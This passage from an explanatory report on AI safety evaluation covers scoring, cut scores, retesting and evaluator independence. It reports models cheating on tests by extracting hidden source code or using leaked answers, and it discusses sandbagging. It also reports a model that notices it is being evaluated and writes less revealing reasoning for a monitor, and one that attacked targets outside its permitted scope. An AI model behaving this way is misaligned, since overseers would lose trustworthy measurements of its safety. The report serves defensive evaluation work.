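|---|---|
| Sandbagging | The system refuses a request in the test but complies with it in a realistic task |
| Unannounced update or replacement | Responses to harmless items have also changed by more than repeated runs would explain |
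| Changed system prompt or filter | The rise disappears when the evaluator restores March's prompt and filters |
| Genuine improvement | The rise also appears on new kinds of attack and in realistic tasks, and the system still answers harmless requests |

The evaluator should restore the old prompt and filters first, because this takes little effort and a changed prompt can also alter the fingerprint. The evaluator can then use the developer's update records to rule out some of the remaining explanations. If a capability score has fallen instead, further training can help show whether the model still has the ability. If the ability returns after too little training to teach it, the model probably never lost it.

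Test results can have more than one explanation, as in OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models continue it with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

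When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't state might. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real version chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, Li and colleagues found that replacing even the last nine messages of a conversation still leaves traces of the model that wrote the rest.

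A more serious problem is that the monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, so some of the drop in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than less misbehaviour. Checking a sample of actions without the reasoning would help to distinguish these explanations, at least for misbehaviour that leaves a visible trace.

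### Deciding how to score cheating

A model can also pass an item without doing the task. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Suppose a system attempts 20 long tasks, passes six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its score can be 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the scoring rule. The same choice had a far larger effect on METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon:

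| Cheating counts as | Score in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 6 of 20, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No result | 6 of 12, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure shows what the model did legitimately, but the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at the task with skill at defeating the test.

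METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. For a cyberattack test, counting every cheat as a failure could be especially misleading, since breaking into the test environment may itself show the dangerous skill.

The best remedy is often to close the loophole and run the item again. Anthropic did this for 11 problems that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. With the leaked answers removed, eight solutions were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. For another configuration of the same model, Anthropic marked three such solutions as incorrect. The choice between the two methods made little difference here, but it could decide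 a result close to a cut score.

The battery's written plan should therefore fix the definition of cheating, the main scoring rule and the conditions for a rerun before anyone sees the results. It should also fix the wording of each task, because small changes can greatly affect the model's behavior. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who added the more explicit wording between rounds of testing might mistake the drop in attacks for better alignment.

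The evaluator also needs a plan for detecting cheating. Anthropic found the three extra BrowseComp cases only after it improved its detection software, so the evaluator should save complete records of each run and apply any new detector to the old records too. The report on each sitting can give the score under all three rules and list the cheating rate separately as a propensity result. If the three scores fall on different sides of the cut score, the evaluator should call the result inconclusive and repeat the test with the loopholes closed.

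## Turning battery results into a release decision

Even when a test result is inconclusive, the evaluator has to tell the developer whether the system may be released. This requires a decision rule, written before the test, that sets the cutoff score, the acceptable statistical uncertainty, and how often the developer may try again.

### Where a cut score comes from

Examination boards often set pass marks with the Angoff method, in which experts picture a candidate who only just deserves to pass, estimate that candidate's chance of passing each item, and average the estimates. For the 25 cyberattack capability items, they would picture a system that only just gives an ordinary criminal group useful help. If the estimates average 40%, the cut score is 10 passes. Nobody has observed such a borderline system, so the experts should make their estimates separately. If their averages range from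 30% to 50%, the cut score could be from 7 to 12 passes, and for a dangerous capability the low end is the safer choice.

A developer can also base a threshold on human performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses human scores to set "benchmarks of notable capability". On a virology test with images, the benchmark is the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. A human baseline is easy to defend but a weak guide to harm, because attacks don't suddenly become likely when a model matches an average expert on exam questions.

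The designer of a safeguard test can start with the number of harmful responses that would be tolerable in a year and calculate the corresponding failure rate.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a cut score. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its protections and released the model.

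### Why the bare score is not enough

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats approval as a hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption. The evaluator sets the chance of approving an unsafe system, usually at 5%, and accepts that some safe systems will be held back.

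In practice, the evaluator compares the limit with a confidence bound. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. The lower bound does the same for a result this bad. With 400 safeguard items and a limit of 5%, exact bounds give three outcomes:

| Failures out of 400 | Observed rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Up to 3% | Pass: the upper bound is below 5% |
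| 13 to 27 | 3.25% to 6.75% | Inconclusive |
| 28 or more | 7% or more | Fail: the lower bound is above 5% |

A rule based on the bare score would pass any system with up to 20 failures, so a system with a true failure rate of 6% would pass nearly a quarter of the time. Under the stricter rule, even a system at exactly 5% passes less than 4% of the time. But the stricter rule also makes safe systems less likely to pass. One with a true rate of 2% passes 94% of the time, but one at 3% passes only 58% of the time. More test items would narrow the inconclusive band.

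*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) applied a similar rule to a small language model, with a one-sided bound on each side and three permitted outcomes: pass, fail, and inconclusive. The rule was fixed in advance, which matters most for inconclusive results. If nobody has decided how to treat them, people who want to release the system will count them as passes. The cautious default is to count them as failures until more test items settle the matter.

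An automated judge changes the limit itself. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe responses, Feng and colleagues convert the true limit α into a limit on flagged responses:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 3% and a true limit of 5%, α′ is 6.85%. If the judge grades 4,000 responses, chance variation lowers the highest acceptable flagged rate to about 6.2%. But the TPR and FPR are also estimates. If they come from 1,000 responses graded by people, 50 of them real failures, the flagged rate has to be below about 5.7%. Feng and colleagues found that this uncertainty about the judge made every practical method they tried perform worse. With a poor enough judge, a test that uses only the human grades is more likely to approve a safe system than one that uses the judge.

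### Passing everywhere or passing on average

An average can hide a complete failure in one risk area, as China's combined pass mark showed, and good behaviour on cyberattacks does not reduce the harm from a pathogen.

Averaging is reasonable when the results are partial measures of one thing, such as responses to different ways of asking for the same malware. Some trade-offs between areas may also be acceptable if the harm is limited and reversible. A developer might accept slightly more needless refusals to treat vulnerable users better. But mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and large cyberattacks each need their own pass mark, because the harm could be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. For example, according to OpenAI's account of preparing Astra for release, a model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two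 criteria, so a low result on one can't offset a high result on the other.

### The price of many tests

If a system must pass every area, adding areas makes it harder for a safe system to pass, and no easier for an unsafe one. Suppose each area's test wrongly flags a safe system 5% of the time. With 12 independent areas, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Over four rounds a year, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%.

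A developer that gets a false alarm nearly every year will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Several methods reduce false alarms, but each lets more real failures through. The table uses an assumed 20% chance that a single test misses a real failure of a given size.

| Rule | False alarm in one round | False alarm in four rounds | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag each area at 5% | 46% | 91% | 20% |
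| Flag each area at 0.42% (5% divided by 12) | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| Flag at 5%, then confirm on a reserve form | 3% | 11% | 36% |
| No confirmation for three severe areas, confirmation for the other nine | 16% | 51% | 20% in severe areas, 36% in the others |

Dividing the 5% among the areas, known as the Bonferroni correction, requires no extra testing but misses more than half of the real failures. Confirmation gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses, but it requires extra secret items. It still misses more real failures than a single test, because a system that has failed once can pass the second test by luck.

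The last rule seems best for a safety battery. A false alarm about biological weapons may cause a delay of a few weeks, while a missed failure could lead to deaths, so the evaluator should accept more false alarms in the severe areas. False alarms may be somewhat less common in practice than the table shows, because results in different areas tend to rise and fall together.

### Trying again after a failure

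Retesting creates the same problem within a single area. A system with a 20% chance of passing will pass at least once in three independent tries 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), even if the developer changes nothing between tries.

The developer will normally have changed something, and forbidding retests would punish real repairs. A fair procedure lets the developer learn from the failure but not from the items that will decide the next attempt:

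1. The evaluator discloses the failed items, apart from any anchors, and retires them.
2. The developer uses them to find the cause and repair it.
3. The evaluator retests the system on a sealed form that the developer has never seen.
4. The log counts every attempt, including runs that someone stopped early.

The pass mark also has to depend on the number of attempts allowed. On the 400-item test, a system with a failure rate at the 5% limit would have about a 10% chance of passing at least one of three attempts if each allowed up to 12 failures. Lowering the maximum to 10 failures reduces that chance to below 3%. The lower maximum has to apply from the first attempt, because nobody can withdraw a pass already given under the higher one. A developer that wants only one attempt can keep the maximum of 12.

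After the last permitted attempt, the developer should have to make a substantial change, such as further training, before starting a new series. Otherwise, it could start a new series after every small adjustment.

### Watching results as they arrive

Some evaluators look at each result, decide what to try next, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid under this procedure. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value, the usual measure of statistical surprise, is certain to find a "significant" failure eventually, even in a safe system.

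Anytime-valid inference solves this by treating the test as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the resulting measure, the e-value, as a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair if the system is safe, so large winnings are evidence that the system is unsafe. The guarantee holds no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when they stop testing.

Suppose a system is supposed to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and the evaluator suspects that the true figure is nearer 80%. The evaluator starts with $1 of imaginary money and stakes all of it on every item:

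- After a failure, the money is multiplied by 0.20/0.10, or 2.
- After a refusal, it is multiplied by 0.80/0.90, or 0.89.

If the system refuses exactly 90% of requests, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1 after rounding, so the game is fair. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare a failure at $20 with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

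| Items so far | Failures so far | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | $2.81 |
| 10 | 4 | $7.89 |
| 15 | 5 | $9.85 |
| 20 | 7 | $27.68 |

Because the betting test can stop at any time, it needs more failures to reach this conclusion than a test fixed in advance at 20 items, which would have needed only five. But if the system's true failure rate is 30%, the betting test needs only about 26 items on average, and the rest stay secret.

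The evaluator can also carry the money over from one quarter to the next, because e-values from different times can be multiplied, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. The 5% error limit then covers all the rounds in an area together, and raising the target from $20 to $240 extends it to all 12 areas. The bets need unrelated test items, because five variants of one successful attack would turn $1 into $32 even though the evaluator had found only one weakness.

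Zhou and colleagues designed their method for auditors who search for a model's weaknesses. It tests two opposing claims at once. The first is that the model meets the limit in every group of inputs above a minimum size, which was 5% of all inputs in their experiments. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group where it doesn't. The auditor bets against each claim with a separate pot of money, and the audit ends when either pot reaches the target. To avoid passing a system too early, the auditor decides in advance how many items to examine before betting against the second claim. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance before then.

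One trial of the method used software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The average would have passed the 83% limit set for the trial. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate experiment with a deliberately weakened model, an auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 items.

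Weaker auditors often passed models that had faults. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for evidence of safety, when it shows only that one search found no faults.

The same mathematics also works for checks after release. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a test that compares a model's responses with those of an earlier version and controls the rate of false alarms. Given enough responses, the test will detect a change in behaviour, but someone still has to work out whether the change is dangerous.

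### One year for an imaginary provider

Suppose a provider releases a model in January and tests 12 risk areas. Three are severe and get 400 items each, and the other nine get 100 each, so a full form has 2,100 items. The provider runs a full form before release and another each quarter, which is more often than it needs to for the European Code's six-monthly reports. It also runs a 120-item check at each of 12 trigger points, such as a new filter or tool. It keeps a reserve form with the same blueprint sealed.

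| Part of the programme | Times a year | Items each time | Items run on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short check | 12 | 120 | 1,440 |
| Full form before release | 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Quarterly re-test | 3 | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Reserve form, by area | 1 severe area and 4 others | 400 or 100 | 800 |
| Total | | | 10,640 |

In the April re-test, the system fails 31 of the 400 cyber safeguard items, a clear failure. Because this is a severe area, the provider sends cyber requests to an older model that passed without waiting for confirmation, much as Anthropic's apps switch to Claude Opus when Fable 5's filters trigger. The evaluator discloses the 320 items on the failed form that aren't anchors, and the developer finds that most of the failures involve requests split over several turns. After the repair, the system fails 8 of the 400 reserve items, within the maximum of 10, so the new version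 passes on its second recorded attempt.

Two of the other areas also raise alarms in April. One passes its 100 reserve items and needs no repair. The other fails again, so the developer repairs it and the evaluator retests it on another 100 sealed items. This brings the total used in April to 700 of the 800 reserve items planned for the year, and the evaluator has to refill the reserves for those areas before July.

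A fifth of each full form consists of anchors, so four forms use up 6,720 other items. Adding the 800 reserve items and the yearly replacement of a pool of 480 for short checks makes 8,000 new items a year. The costs below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New items | 8,000 at $50 for each accepted item | $400,000 |
| Human checks of the judge | 2,000 responses at $10 | $20,000 |
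| Model responses and automated grading | 34,640 at $0.25 | $8,660 |
| Total | | $428,660 |

The responses include 24,000 from three frozen reference models, which answer every new item once. For a short exchange, 25 cents per response is realistic. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output. A response with 2,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output therefore costs about 22 cents, which leaves 3 cents for a cheaper model to grade it.

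Writing items accounts for 93% of the total cost, so running fewer tests on the same items would save almost nothing. Using each ordinary item on two full forms would save $168,000 but would expose those items more. The price per item is the least certain assumption. If experts in virology or computer security charged $500 for each accepted item, the year would cost about $4 million. The budget leaves out staff salaries, outside evaluators and long agent tasks.

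### How companies combine scores and judgement

Real release decisions are less mechanical than this. In the June card, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 crossed two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 against a benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic attributed the 0.77, which was slightly worse than earlier models' scores, to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded. It still treated the model as having CB-1 abilities. That was its default unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary, so the scores had little influence on the decision.

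CB-2 was harder to judge. In one exercise, six pairs of people used Mythos 5. Three pairs included a general biologist, and the other three included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. In 16 hours, the pairs produced plans that graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But expert reviewers found few new ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It added filters for advanced biology to the public version. A Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination after specialists write up the evidence.

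The judgement seems reasonable, and no set of multiple-choice questions could have replaced it. But outsiders will find it hard to check a threshold that has no number. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on a later Anthropic model, Mowshowitz complains that the scores keep rising while nobody explains what score would have been high enough.

Mowshowitz objects more strongly to a threshold that does have a number. One sign Anthropic looks for is AI causing a sustained doubling of the company's pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, and faster research work may not speed up progress by the same factor. Still, it illustrates why the rule should use an upper bound. The estimate of 1.9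 is below the threshold of 2, but the upper bound of 3 is above it, so Anthropic can't rule out having crossed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This separation usefully leaves room for judgement without giving every result equal weight. It protects against wishful thinking only if the company assigns each test to a group before seeing the result.

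A written rule can leave similar room for expert judgment. For example, it might let experts hold back a system that passed, but require them to record their reasons and get a second signature from someone outside the product team before releasing one that failed in an area of severe risk.

### Who chooses the form and who sees the results

The person who picks the test form can influence the result by choosing the easier of two forms or by deciding that a bad run didn't count, so that person should gain nothing from the release. In a company that tests its own models, at minimum, a separate team should draw the form at random and report to someone other than the head of the product. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its June card in-house, although outside evaluators also contributed to its decisions.

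An outside tester may still lack independence, because a firm that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their skills and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The proposal may still change. The AI Office presented it to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, and they suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence.

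The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. A narrow test blueprint limits an independent tester in the same way, so the contract should let the tester add items and extend any test that turns up something worrying.

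Giving evaluators closer access to a company can make them less independent. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of embedded evaluators. Outsiders who work inside a company can see failed attempts that never reach a report, but they may also come to share the staff's deadlines and assumptions. Paying them from a common industry fund and moving them to another company after a year or two would reduce that risk.

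The people who can stop the release should receive the full results at the same time as the development team, so that nobody can soften them first. Developers need to know which areas failed and see the items released for repair, but nothing from the sealed forms. A regulator should receive the complete log. The public can see the cut scores, the number of attempts and the outcome in each area, except where an outcome would help an attacker. The number of attempts should appear beside every pass, because passing on the third try is weaker evidence of safety than passing on the first.
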